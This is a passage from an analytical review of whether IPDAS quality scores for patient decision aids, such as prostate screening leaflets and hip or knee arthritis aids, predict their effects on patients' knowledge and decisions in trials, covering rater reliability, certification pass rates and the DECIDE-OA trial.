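The screening rate alone cannot show whether the aids worked, because an aid may lead some men to have the test and as many others to decline it. Values-choice congruence would be more informative, but the review did not include it as an outcome.

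The knowledge gains in the eight trials ranged from about 4 to 50 points, and I² was 98%, so there was plenty of variation that a score might explain. The team used meta-regression to test whether three weaknesses in how researchers ran the trials explained it: poor concealment of the next man's group at enrolment, data collectors who knew which group a man was in, and missing data. None of them did. The team did not test the scores this way, so the review is not evidence that the scores fail to predict effects.

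### The scores beside the trial results

Three aids had the lowest score, 2. One was a flyer meant to be cheap and easy to read, so that clinics could send it to everyone. In *Shared decision making in prostate-specific antigen testing*, Landrey, Matlock and colleagues (2013) mailed it to men before an annual check-up. Prosdex, a website with video clips of acted patient experiences and a tool for weighing the arguments, scored highest, at 10. In *Supporting Informed Decision Making for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA) Testing*, Evans, Joseph-Williams and colleagues (2010) tested it with 514 men in South Wales.

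Two of the other trials each compared two versions of an aid. Partin, Nelson and colleagues (2004), in *Randomized trial examining the effect of two prostate cancer screening educational interventions*, tested a booklet that scored 4 and a video that scored 6. Kathryn Taylor and colleagues tested a booklet and a website that both scored 9. I.M. Matters summarised their trial in *Decision aids increased knowledge about prostate cancer but didn't affect screening rates* (2013).

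The table lists all 12 trials with a scored aid. Each knowledge gain is the difference from usual care in points out of 100. Most come from Riikonen and colleagues' published figures, but those for Partin's and Evans's trials are simple conversions of results in the trial reports. A negative number in the last column means less decisional conflict.

| Score out of 10 | Aid | Knowledge gain | Decisional conflict |
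|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mailed flyer, Landrey and colleagues | 4 | – |
| 2 | Telephone education and booklet, 2012 | 7 | −5.7 |
| 2 | Video or booklet, 2006 | 12 | – |
| 4 | Video, leaflet and individual session, 2012 | 34 | – |
| 4 | Booklet, Partin and colleagues | 4 | – |
| 5 | Leaflet, 2001 | 13 | – |
| 6 | Video, Partin and colleagues | 5 | – |
| 6 | The same video with a leaflet, 1999 | 9 | – |
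| 7 | Booklet, 2008 (African American men; other men) | 11; 7 | −5.8; −1.0 |
| 7 | British leaflet, 2006 | 50 | – |
| 9 | Booklet or website, 2007 | 15 | −10.4 |
| 9 | Booklet or website, Taylor and colleagues | 13 | −2.9 |
| 10 | Prosdex website, Evans and colleagues | 11 | −7.4 |

The three aids that scored 2 raised knowledge by 4, 7 and 12 points, and the three that scored 9 or 10 raised it by 11, 13 and 15, which fits the idea that higher-scoring aids teach more. But the two largest gains, 34 and 50 points, came from aids that scored 4 and 7.

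The rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the gains, is about 0.4 for the 13 rows, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.8. That interval includes both no link and a strong link. The correlation is calculated from the table and does not appear in the review. The calculation gives every row equal weight and treats the rows as independent, although the booklet and video in Partin's trial share a control group.

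The result also depends on how one converts the knowledge tests to a common scale. Evans and colleagues asked 12 true-or-false questions and subtracted a mark for each wrong answer, so scores could range from −12 to +12. Men who used Prosdex averaged 4.90, and men in the control group who answered the same questionnaire averaged 2.17. The difference of 2.73 marks is 11% of the 24-mark range, which gives the 11 points in the table. But it is 23% of the 12 marks a man could earn, and using 23 instead of 11 raises the correlation from about 0.4 to above 0.5. The questions also differed between most of the trials, so men who gained the same number of points in different trials may not have learned the same amount.

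One pair of trials did use the same questions, because Evans and colleagues took those for their Prosdex trial from the 2006 trial of the British leaflet. The leaflet scored three points lower than Prosdex on the checklist but had a much larger effect, at 50 points compared with 11 or 23. Differences in who took part may explain some of this gap. Evans and colleagues excluded men who had already had a PSA test, only 16% of the men they invited agreed to take part, and almost half of those who reported their education had a college or university degree.

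Several other differences could obscure a link or create one:

- The score describes the material, but some trials tested more than that. The aid that scored 4 and added 34 points came with an individual education session.
- The two largest gains occurred where control groups knew little, at 13% and 25%, which fits the effect of baseline knowledge described earlier.
- Researchers tested some men straight after they used the aid and others weeks later.
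- Nine of the 12 trials had a high overall risk of bias.

There is even less evidence on decisional conflict, with results from only five trials. The two aids that scored 9 reduced it by 10.4 and 2.9 points. The smaller reduction may partly reflect timing, because Taylor's team followed men for 13 months and the effect shrank over that period.

### Two versions in the same trial

Partin's trial comes closest to a fair test of the score because it compared two aids with different scores. The team randomised 1,152 male veterans to the booklet, the video or usual care, and mailed the materials two weeks before an appointment. Afterwards, 893 of them completed a telephone survey.

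Average scores on a ten-question test were 7.44 with the video, 7.26 with the booklet and 6.90 with usual care. The video, which had the higher IPDAS score, therefore beat the booklet by 0.18 of a question. The published P values imply a 95% interval for this difference from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 of a question, so the trial rules out a large advantage for the video on this test, but not a small one.

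More men discussed screening with a doctor in the booklet group (41%) than in the video group (35%) or with usual care (32%). Only the booklet's difference from usual care was statistically significant, but this does not show that the booklet worked better than the video. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the 6-point difference between booklet and video is about −2 to 14 points.

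Men learned little about the accuracy of the test from either aid. A question about it was answered correctly by 28% of men given the video, 22% of those given the booklet and 22% of those given usual care, which was not a significant improvement. Both aids did raise the share who knew about the effectiveness of treatment, from 5% to about 20%. The weak result on accuracy fits the finding that most prostate aids left out figures on it, though Riikonen and colleagues do not report which criteria each of these two aids met.

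Many men in the trial also didn't use the aids. *Effect of Prostate Cancer Screening Educational Interventions on Decision Making Process Outcomes* (Partin, Nelson and colleagues, 2004) reports that only about 56% of the video group and 50% of the booklet group looked at what they received. The averages include everyone, so if one aid did teach more, the measured difference would be only about half the difference among men who used them. The two aids' scores were also just two points apart. Comparing an aid that scored 2 with one that scored 9 would better test whether the score predicts how well an aid works.

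Taylor's trial compared a booklet and a website that had the same score. According to MDedge's *'Decision aids' inform men but don’t alter prostate screening rate*, their content was identical, but the website added narration, pop-up definitions, video testimonials and animation. After one month, 60.4% of the booklet group reported high satisfaction with their decision, compared with 52.2% of the website group and 45.5% of the usual care group. The odds of high satisfaction were 1.38 times as high with the booklet as with the website (1.07 to 1.77). By 13 months the difference was no longer clear (odds ratio 1.24, 0.96 to 1.60).

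The ten-item score could not have predicted this difference, because both versions had the same score. They also improved knowledge by nearly the same amount. After one month, the booklet had added 2.40 correct answers on an 18-item test and the website 2.26. This suggests that content mattered more for knowledge than format did, which favours scoring content. It supports the score only indirectly, because a trial of two aids with equal scores cannot show what happens when scores differ.

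Evans and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving one group the text of Prosdex on paper. Knowledge scores did not differ significantly, at 5.40 with the paper version and 4.90 with the website, although men could consult the paper while they answered the questions. Six months later, 9% of the paper group had had a PSA test, compared with 3% of the website group. However, the trial was too small to study test rates reliably, and its two control groups, which received no aid, differed by a similar amount. Among control men, 9% of those who filled in the first questionnaire had had a test, compared with 2% of those who did not fill it in.

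### When the evidence changes

Most of these trials took place before anyone knew whether PSA screening prevents deaths. Evans and colleagues summarise the first large screening trials, which reported results in 2009. A European trial found 20% fewer deaths from prostate cancer, and its researchers estimated that preventing one death would require testing 1,410 men and treating 48. An American trial found no significant reduction after 7 to 10 years.

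Only two of the 19 trials in the review began recruiting after these results appeared. One was Landrey's trial of a flyer that scored 2, and the other tested an aid with no score. All the trials of higher-scoring aids began earlier, so these trials don't show how well a high-scoring aid with current evidence works. The two later trials had results similar to the average, but Riikonen and colleagues think aids with updated evidence might still help more than the older ones did.

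An aid can keep its points as its content goes out of date. Suppose an aid from 2008 states that no large trial has yet shown whether screening prevents deaths. A rater could reasonably give it the point for covering the effect on deaths. By 2010 the statement would be wrong, but the aid would still cover the topic, so a rater who did not check the latest research might give it the same point. The IPDASi item on update policies would not solve this, because developers may not follow a policy they publish. Riikonen and colleagues recommend linking aids to evidence summaries and guidelines that experts continually update.

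A trial can also miss an aid's outdated facts if the researchers base their knowledge questions on that aid. Men who learned those facts would get full marks, and the trial would report a gain in knowledge. A high IPDAS score could correctly predict the trial's result even though the aid would misinform men who read it now.

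## How consistently raters score aids, and which tested aids reach the pass mark

Each score in the comparisons so far is the judgement of one or two raters, and other raters might have scored the same aid differently. Trained raters agree fairly well on IPDASi totals, but their errors still matter when the set of trials is small. The pass mark is a greater problem for anyone who wants to pick out effective aids. Of 30 aids tested in trials, only 3 would have reached it, yet at least 22 of the other 27 had evidence of improving patients' knowledge.

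### Agreement between raters

To test IPDASi, Elwyn and colleagues had raters score 30 aids. Fifteen came from five large producers. For the rest, the team picked aids at random from an inventory and approached their 36 developers. Thirteen supplied 15 aids, and 18 never replied. Developers with good records may have been more willing to take part, so the sampled aids may be somewhat better than the typical aid of the time.

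The eight raters were researchers in the field, four in the UK and four in North America, and one rater from each region scored each aid. Each rater needed about two hours for a simple leaflet and at least eight for a multimedia website. Two raters would therefore need between 400 and 1,600 hours combined to score 100 aids, so a meta-regression of the 107 knowledge trials in the Cochrane review would take a lot of work.

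Total scores ran from 33 to 82 out of 100, and the intraclass correlation between raters was 0.80. This statistic is 1 when raters always give an aid the same score, and 0 when their scores for the same aid are no more alike than their scores for different aids. Each published score has a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, so a difference between two aids is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 10 points or more. Nineteen of the 30 aids scored between 43 and 62, and many of these are closer together than that. The prostate screening website Prosdex, which met all ten criteria in Riikonen's review, scored 62.5 here and came eighth.

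These margins apply to the average of two experienced raters. Elwyn and colleagues estimated that a score from one new rater would be about twice as imprecise, and expected people from outside the field to do worse than their own raters.

Other teams have used yes-or-no versions of the checklist and reported their agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, Vromans, Tenfelde and colleagues (2019) had pairs of coders rate 21 aids on early breast cancer and found kappas from 0.74 to 0.86. *Quantity over quality*, a review of aids on early abortion methods, reports kappas of 0.74 and 0.85 from samples of a tenth of its aids.

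Durand and colleagues were less satisfied with their four raters. The strictest gave scores about 7 points lower on average than the most generous, and random disagreement had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. But their 30 aids scored from 25 to 83, so errors of this size would leave the ranking broadly intact. Both teams also adjusted scores for each rater's strictness. Someone who compares scores from two separate reviews usually can't do this, and might think an aid is worse when its rater was only stricter.

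### What the first study validated

Besides agreement between raters, Elwyn and colleagues examined the spread of scores and whether the instrument's parts measure related things. They did not examine whether scores predict trial outcomes. Each dimension correlated positively with the total, at 0.31 to 0.68, but the total includes that dimension, which tends to raise the correlation.

Scores on the short and full versions had a correlation of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.92), but this is not evidence about patients either. Both scores came from the same ratings, so if a rater was too generous on a shared item, both went up. The correlation would probably have been lower if separate raters had scored each version. An aid's rank could also differ widely between versions. A website about medicine for high blood pressure came 15th of 30 on the full version and 29th on the short one.

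Two scores that correlate at 0.87 can still differ in how well they predict a third measure. If the full score correlated at 0.3 with an aid's effect, the short score's correlation with that effect could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.73. The extremes are unlikely, but a researcher who validated one version would still have to check the other.

### How rating error hides a link

Random errors in the scores make a real link with trial results look weaker than it is. The size of this effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error:

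observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the trial results).

The formula includes the reliability of the trial results because each result is an estimate from a limited number of patients. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8, similar to the figure for IPDASi, and the trial results have a reliability of 0.6. The square root of 0.8 × 0.6 is about 0.69, so even a score that predicted the effects of aids perfectly would, on average, show a correlation of only about 0.69 with the measured effects. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, and the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting it would rise from about 30 to just over 60.

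Better rating would help only a little. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.89, which raises the ceiling on the observed correlation from 0.69 to 0.73. Larger trials that raised the reliability of the results from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the ceiling to 0.80, even with one rater.

Researchers sometimes reverse the formula and divide an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. An observed 0.35 then becomes 0.5, but the interval around it widens in the same proportion. An interval that included zero still includes it afterwards, so the correction can't turn an inconclusive set of trials into evidence for the score.

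The formula also assumes that errors in the scores are unrelated to the trial results. If raters know which aids did well, they may score those aids more generously, which would make the link between scores and results look too strong. Elwyn and colleagues gave their raters both the aids and publications about them. The raters needed the publications to judge how developers had made and evaluated each aid, but a study of predictive validity would do better to hide the trial results from whoever scores the content.

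### Why most tested aids failed

Durand and colleagues applied the proposed minimum standards to 30 of the 45 aids in the 2009 edition of the Cochrane review, using the first 30 English-language aids they received. Two raters scored each aid. When they disagreed about whether it met a criterion, they settled the matter by discussion.

Twenty-five aids met all six qualifying criteria, but only three also met every certification criterion that applied to them. The most common failures were these:

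| Certification criterion | Aids that failed it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gives an update policy | 25 |
| Cites the evidence | 14 |
| States how uncertain the probabilities are | 12 |
| Names the funding source | 9 |

The nine aids about tests had four more criteria to meet. Five of these aids did not explain what happens when a test finds something that would never have caused problems.

The three aids that passed were about back surgery, an enlarged prostate and heart disease. All came from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which also paid for part of the study under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence. The heart disease aid passed with a total score of 59, while eight aids with higher totals failed. Evidence that passing predicts outcomes would therefore not establish that a high total score does, or vice versa.

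Many aids failed for reasons that had little to do with what patients read. Durand and colleagues calculated that adding an update policy, citations and the funding source would raise the number of passing aids from 3 (10%) to 11 (37%). Developers could put all three items in a background document that patients never open. Adding a statement about uncertainty as well would raise the number to 17 (57%), but this would change what patients read by telling them, for example, that "about 10 in 100" is a best estimate.

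The other 13 aids would need further changes. At least ten failed either a qualifying criterion or a criterion that applies only to aids about tests. Some of these gaps are serious, since four aids did not describe the positive features of each option, and one of those also left out the negative features.

Even so, patients sometimes learned information that was missing from the material. Three of the five aids that did not qualify were for use during a consultation, where the clinician would have explained more aloud. The team asked developers for supporting documents, such as transcripts of these consultations, but received none for 24 of the 30 aids. A low mark could therefore mean that the developers left something out, that the clinician supplied it, or that the raters never saw the document that contained it.

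### An aid that helps patients but fails

One of the aids that missed the pass mark was for patients deciding whether to donate their own blood before heart surgery. It had the fourth-largest odds ratio of the 16 scored trials that Gentles and colleagues analysed, equivalent to raising the share of patients who knew the probabilities from 8% to about 30%. If it missed the mark because it lacked an update policy, there is no reason to expect that it taught patients less.

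The failure still matters when an aid does well in a trial, because the certification criteria exist to prevent harmful bias, which a knowledge test doesn't measure. An aid that hides its funding might raise knowledge scores and still leave out an option that competes with the sponsor's product. As with outdated facts, a trial wouldn't reveal this if its questions came from the aid. Patients might also correctly recall a figure that the aid presents as far more certain than it is.

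The study also can't rule out a link between the pass mark and benefit, because only three of the 30 aids passed. Raters found evidence of improved knowledge for 25 of the 30. If all three aids that passed were among these 25, the success rate would be 100% for aids that passed and 81% (22 of 27) for those that failed. But three aids picked at random from the 30 would all have such evidence 57% of the time, so even this difference would tell us almost nothing. The study also recorded only whether there was evidence of a gain, not how large the gain was, and some of the other five aids may have had trials that never tested knowledge.

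The pass rate is low partly because many of the aids predate the criteria, which were published in 2006. Newer aids can pass more easily because their developers know what raters will look for. *Updated Decision Aid Enabling Women to Choose* reports that a Japanese aid about epidurals in childbirth met all six qualifying criteria and all six certification criteria that apply to treatments. The aid met only 15 of the 28 quality criteria, although five of these apply only to tests. If most new aids pass, passing will do little to distinguish the more effective ones.

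### Scores that contain the outcome

The two effectiveness items in IPDASi inflate the link between total scores and trial results, and the ten aids in *What information is used in treatment decision aids* show by how much. All ten had been through randomised trials. On the 16-item short form, nine aids got the point for improved knowledge and seven got the one for improved decision quality. (The review gives the range of totals as 9 to 16, but its marks for individual items add up to totals of 10 to 16.)

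An aid on diabetes medication scored 11 and an aid on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) scored 10. Both scored 10 out of 14 without the two effectiveness items, and the diabetes aid gained its extra point for knowledge. The PTSD aid's trial, in 27 veterans, seems to have reported treatment preferences but not knowledge, so the aid may have lost that point because nobody measured knowledge.

Across all ten aids, the correlation between total score and number of effectiveness points is 0.81. It falls to 0.60 (approximate 95% interval −0.05 to 0.89) when those points are removed from the total. The first figure is weaker evidence for the checklist than it looks, because it partly correlates the trial results with themselves. Both correlations were calculated from the published marks and do not appear in the review.

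An aid can also get a point for effectiveness when its trials conflict. An aid on statins got the point for knowledge because patients who used it in one trial knew more than the control group. In another trial of the same aid, knowledge did not differ between the groups.

Spronk, Meijers and colleagues (2019) reviewed aids for advanced colorectal and lung cancer in *Availability and effectiveness of decision aids for supporting shared decision making*. They gave seven evaluated aids an "IPDAS" score from 1 to 7, but used only the checklist's seven criteria on effectiveness. These include whether the aid helps patients know their options, see which features matter most to them and make a choice that matches their values. Testing whether this score predicts effectiveness would be circular, because the score is itself a rating of effectiveness.

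The rating is also loose. A decision board on radiotherapy scored 5 based on a study with no control group, while a chemotherapy booklet tested in a randomised trial scored 3. A communication aid called CONNECT scored 7, including the point for matching choices to values, although the trial outcomes that Spronk and colleagues list for it do not measure that match.

IPDAS scores are easy to confuse because different scales share the name. A booklet on chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer scored 62 out of 100 from Elwyn and colleagues, and what appears to be the same booklet scored 6 out of 7 from Spronk and colleagues. The first score mostly measures the booklet and how its developers made it, while the second measures its effects on patients. *A scoping review of web-based, interactive, personalized decision-making tools*, which covers breast cancer, uses another scale, from 0 to 63,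 that combines both. Anyone using published IPDAS scores in a meta-regression would have to go back to the individual items and remove those on effectiveness.

### Items that every aid meets

Vromans and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the two effectiveness items, because many of the 21 breast cancer aids they scored had no published evaluation. They counted how many of the other 36 items each aid met. The results ranged from 31% to 92%, with a mean of 64%. Some items did not vary at all between aids, so the scores may be less suited to a test of predictive validity than this range suggests.

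All 21 aids listed the treatment options and asked women to think about which features mattered most to them, so these items could not help to explain why one aid works better than another. The same is almost true of explaining the options' positive and negative features, which 20 aids did. The differences in the totals came from other items. Four aids gave an update policy, five reported an acceptable readability level, 12 had been tested with patients, and five gave no probabilities. If the total did predict outcomes among these aids, it would do so through items like these. Vromans and colleagues could not check this, mainly because too few of the aids had outcome data.

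The ten aids rated on the short form varied even less. All ten met the four items on information, the item on impartial review and the item on funding, so six of the 16 points were the same for every aid.

An item that every aid fails is equally uninformative. Li and colleagues rated nine aids on clot-dissolving treatment for stroke, and all nine failed the same certification criterion. That failure was enough to keep them from passing.

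Lack of variation in ratings can also distort measures of agreement. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards*, a paper on a Portuguese version of the criteria, reports a content validity index of 0.97 but a kappa of −0.02. Kappa is probably so low because nearly all the ratings of the criteria were high. Chance alone would then produce almost complete agreement, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance.

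A narrow range of total scores weakens correlations in a predictable way. If r is the correlation in a varied set of materials, and u is the standard deviation of scores in a narrower set divided by the standard deviation in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower set is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r at 0.5 and scores half as spread out, this gives a correlation of 0.28. Rating error also lowers the correlation more, because the errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink. At a reliability of 0.8, real differences account for four times as much variance as error does. Halving their spread cuts their variance to a quarter, which makes it equal to the error variance and lowers the reliability to 0.5. If the reliability of the trial results is still 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting that would require about 340 trials, and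 the whole Cochrane review has 209.

Stricter questions can restore some of the variation. Vromans and colleagues used a second checklist, on how the aids communicate, and judged that 19 of the 21 presented information unevenly. Nine gave more space to one treatment than to another. Of the 16 that included statistics, only five displayed them similarly for each option. The original item on positive and negative features, which 20 aids met, could not have revealed these differences. Some of the imbalance may be justified, because one operation can have more side effects to describe than another, but researchers could test whether the imbalance affects what patients understand.

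An item that every aid meets may still be essential. For example, women could hardly choose between operations if their aid didn't name the operations, and reviewers exclude such material before scoring. Researchers can't tell from existing aids' scores how much a universal feature contributes. They would have to give some patients a version without it.

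## Trials of fuller aids against simpler ones

In most of the comparisons so far, the patients, the questions and often the decision differed as well as the aid. Randomising patients between two decision aids avoids this problem. In the main example, DECIDE-OA, patients with hip or knee arthritis learned more from a short aid than from a long one, but the same share of each group were well informed and received the treatment they preferred. Both aids had the same IPDAS result, so the trial tests the effect of differences in content and format, not of the score.

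### What a direct comparison removes

In the earlier model, the gain in each trial was a + b × score + other differences between trials. When one trial includes two aids, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the differences between trials, including those in baseline knowledge, and leaves

difference in knowledge = b × (difference in score) + effect of other differences between the aids.

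Because of the last term, such a trial isolates the score only if the aids are otherwise the same.

Direct comparisons are also scarce. The DECIDE-OA study protocol, *Comparative Effectiveness of Decision Support Strategies for Joint Replacement Surgery* (Sepucha, 2017), reports more than 115 trials comparing decision aids with usual care but few comparing one aid with another. A more recent trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026), also compared an aid with usual care, randomising surgeons in two Danish departments to use the aid during consultations or not.

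### Two aids for hip and knee arthritis

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint and can make walking painful. Replacing the joint gives 80 to 90% of patients nearly complete pain relief, but 1 to 5% have serious complications, and recovery takes considerable time and effort. Waiting does not make the operation less effective. Patients with similar X-rays can therefore reasonably make different choices, depending on how much the pain bothers them and how they feel about surgery.

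DECIDE-OA compared aids from two commercial producers, Health Dialog and Healthwise. Mangla, Bedair and colleagues (2019), in *Protocol for a randomised trial evaluating the comparative effectiveness of strategies*, describe their features:

| Feature | Long aid (Health Dialog) | Short aid (Healthwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | DVD of 42 to 44 minutes with a booklet of 38 to 40 pages, or online | Online, or a 17-page brochure |
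| Treatments without surgery | Covers several separately, including physical therapy, walking aids and pain medication | Discusses them in general terms |
| Probabilities as numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Patients' stories | Yes | No |
| Help with values | Implicit, through the stories | Explicit, as patients rate their goals and concerns |

Both aids met all seven IPDAS criteria for counting as a decision aid and eight of the nine criteria for lowering the risk of a biased decision. (Version 4.0 of the list has six criteria of each kind for treatments, so these totals come from a different version.) Washington State had also certified both aids. The trial's researchers rated the long aid, but the short aid's rating came from the Ottawa inventory of decision aids, so the match might partly reflect differences between raters.

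Because the two aids have equal scores, b × (difference in score) is zero whatever the value of b. The trial can still show how much two aids with the same result on these criteria differ in their effects. The two aids might have had different totals on the full IPDASi, which covers many more features.

Sepucha's team expected the long aid to do better on knowledge and on the quality of decisions, because it had more information and used video to make it vivid. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, the earlier review that Sepucha led with Thomson, gives some support for this, noting that the 2011 Cochrane review had found larger gains in knowledge from more complex aids. The one advantage the team expected from the short aid was that its rating exercise would leave more patients with a clear preference.

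### What the trial found

The trial took place at three hospitals in Massachusetts. Patients received one of the aids about two weeks before they saw a surgeon. They completed surveys before the visit, about a week after it and about six months after the visit or operation. Four of the eight surgeons, chosen at random, received a page on each patient's goals and treatment preference. This page made no difference to the main result, and surgeons seem to have made little use of it.

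The main outcome was the share of patients who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred. Patients counted as well informed if they answered at least three of five multiple-choice questions correctly. The first three rows below come from Sepucha (2021), *Evaluating different ways to help patients make informed choices about surgery*, and the last comes from Mass General's *Optimizing Decision Aids About Surgery for Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis*.

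| Outcome | Long aid | Short aid | Short minus long (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score | 73.1% | 81.9% | 8.8 points (6.0 to 11.6) |
| Well informed and received preferred treatment | 67.1% | 67.3% | 0.2 points (−6.4 to 6.6) |
| Surgery within six months | 62.5% | 57.6% | −5.0 points (−10.4 to 0.4) |
| No clear preference before the visit | 39% | 38% | – |

None of the three predictions held, and the difference in knowledge was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. That difference, 8.8 points, is a little under half a question out of five. The interval includes 10 points, which Mangla and colleagues had set as the smallest important change. In the 2024 Cochrane review, decision aids raised knowledge by an average of 11.9 points over usual care. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice between two aids with the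 same IPDAS result can affect knowledge almost as much as whether patients get an aid at all.

Knowledge may have been lower with the long aid because fewer people finished it, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 73% of participants reported viewing most or all of the material they received. Yet among patients who said they had reviewed all of their aid, average knowledge before the visit was 79% with the long aid and 90% with the short one, a gap at least as large as the overall one. These patients chose to finish, so the two groups may no longer be comparable.

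The test may also have favored the short aid. Five questions can cover only a small part of a 40-page booklet, and patients who learned about walking aids or injections from the booklet would get no credit unless a question asked about them. The trial shows that patients learned the tested facts better from the short aid, but those given the long aid may have learned more facts overall.

Deliberate or unconscious favouritism is a less likely explanation. Sepucha helped develop the questionnaire, and in 2013 she declared salary and research support from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which produced aids jointly with Health Dialog. A bias from that connection would have favoured the long aid, which did worse.

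A more serious weakness is that the team randomised 1,911 patients, but only 1,124 were eligible and consented, and only 967 returned the survey after the visit. Patients consented by completing the first survey after the team had sent them their aid, so the aid itself could have affected who took part. If people who found the long aid tiring were more likely to drop out, the long aid would look better than it was, and the true gap in knowledge would be larger than the one measured. Other patterns of dropout could have the opposite effect.

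A smaller trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Two Distinct Shared Decision-Making Aids*, gave 147 patients with advanced hip or knee arthritis either a booklet or a booklet with a DVD. Knowledge improved in both groups. As with the print and video versions of the prostate aids, adding a format is not the same as meeting more IPDAS criteria.

### Why the extra knowledge made no difference

Patients who used one aid learned more than those who used the other, but they were no more likely to be both well informed and given the treatment they preferred. Part of the reason is that the threshold for being well informed was a knowledge score of 60%. With averages of 73% and 82%, many patients in both groups were above it. A patient who got five questions right instead of four scored 20 points higher, but she would have counted as well informed with four.

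The other part is that the outcome also requires a match between preference and treatment. Mass General gives this breakdown for the whole sample:

- 74% received the treatment they had preferred a week after the visit.
- 16% had preferred surgery but had not had it within six months.
- 10% had no clear preference a week after the visit.

About 67% of patients were well informed and also received their preferred treatment. Since 74% received their preferred treatment, roughly nine in ten of those patients were already well informed. Making every patient well informed could therefore have raised the main result only from 67% to 74%, unless the aid also changed which treatments patients preferred or received.

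A decision aid has limited influence over that match. Of the 150 patients who wanted surgery and had not had it, 50 had an operation scheduled and counted as failures because it had not yet taken place. Others may have had a surgeon who advised against operating or a health problem that made surgery too risky. The percentages imply that almost no patients had surgery they preferred to avoid, which is arguably the mismatch that a decision aid should do most to prevent.

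The result on the main outcome is still informative because its interval is narrow. The team had planned the trial to detect a rise from 65% to 83%, and the interval excludes a difference of even 7 percentage points in either direction. This is evidence that the two aids differ little or not at all on this measure, whereas the meta-regressions' intervals were too wide to exclude a useful link with scores. The finding applies only to these two aids, and because the trial had no usual-care group, it doesn't show how much either one helped.

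Sepucha also looked at whether patients who met both conditions had better health later. Their overall health improved by 0.04 points more than that of other patients (0.02 to 0.07), on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Their knee symptoms improved by 4.9 points more out of 100 (1.5 to 8.3), and there was no clear difference for hips. This is weak evidence that the outcome is valid, because patients were not randomised to meet the conditions. Those who failed to meet them included people who wanted a new joint and were still waiting for one, whose symptoms would improve less simply because they had not had the operation. The protocol also set the smallest important change in overall health at 0.1, more than twice the observed difference.

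### Exercises that ask patients what matters

The IPDAS criteria reward aids that help patients work out their values. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) includes such help in the minimum content of a decision aid and lists probabilities and patients' stories as optional.

Aids can meet the IPDASi item on values in very different ways. One might include only a prompt for readers to consider what is important to them. Another might show several patients explaining their choices, so viewers notice whose reasons they share. In an explicit exercise, patients rate each goal or concern, and the aid could also use the ratings to show which option fits them better. A rater could reasonably give all of these high marks, and Vromans and colleagues found that all 21 breast cancer aids in their study met the item. The score therefore gives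 little indication of which kind of help an aid offers, even if some kinds work better than others.

DECIDE-OA compared two of these approaches. The long aid relied on stories, and the short one had patients rate their goals and concerns. Before the visit, 39% of patients given the long aid and 38% of those given the short one had no clear preference. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for this difference is roughly 6 points either way, which rules out a large advantage for the ratings. By a week after the visit, the shares had fallen to 10% and 11%. Talking to a surgeon probably explains much of that fall, though patients also had more time to think.

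This comparison does not isolate the effect of the exercise, because the long aid also helped patients consider their values, through stories that may have worked as well as the ratings. The extra detail on nonsurgical treatments might also have made some patients more certain and others less so.

Earlier trials seemed to favour explicit exercises. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* reports that, in eight trials from the 2011 Cochrane review, aids with explicit exercises raised the share of patients who made informed choices based on their values (relative risk 1.3, 1.1 to 1.5). The paper's discussion describes this as a comparison with simple aids, but its results section does not name a comparison group. If some control patients had usual care, the gain could have come from other parts of the aid rather than the exercises.

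The other reason is that six of the eight trials used versions of the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. In some versions, patients count as making an informed choice if they pass a knowledge test, feel clear about their values and can say which option they prefer. Patients can meet all three conditions even if the option they prefer doesn't fit their values. According to the review, the pooled result may simply repeat earlier trial findings that decision aids increase knowledge and reduce decisional conflict.

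Stacey, Carley and colleagues also found no difference between implicit and explicit methods in their indirect comparisons. Both these comparisons and DECIDE-OA tested one form of help against another, so neither shows that the exercises are useless.

A cleaner trial would give everyone the same aid and add the exercise for half of them. If it used the same outcome as DECIDE-OA, it would need, by a standard calculation, about 1,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 67% to 72%, or about 310 for a rise from 67% to 77%. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 systematic review and meta-analysis by Witteman and colleagues for the IPDAS evidence update, is probably the fullest treatment of which exercise designs help.

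### One patient, three verdicts

A hypothetical case shows the trouble with measuring values-choice congruence. A woman with severe arthritis in one knee sees a surgeon. A week later, she rates the importance of relieving her pain at 9 out of 10 and of avoiding surgery at 4. She answers four of five knowledge questions correctly and says she is clear about what matters to her. But she prefers not to have surgery for now, because she looks after her husband and nobody could take over while she recovers. Six months later she has not had the operation.

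DECIDE-OA would compare her treatment with her stated preference. She preferred no surgery and had none, so her choice counts as congruent. Since she also passed the knowledge test, she would count as a success on the main outcome.

Other researchers compare the treatment with the patient's values. *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, the protocol for a trial on knee replacement, requires a match between patients' values and whether they have had surgery by the final assessment. One way to judge the match is to fit a regression to all the patients in a trial and see which treatment it predicts from each patient's ratings. Suppose the result is

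log odds of surgery = −1 + 0.5 × (importance of pain relief) − 0.6 × (importance of avoiding surgery).

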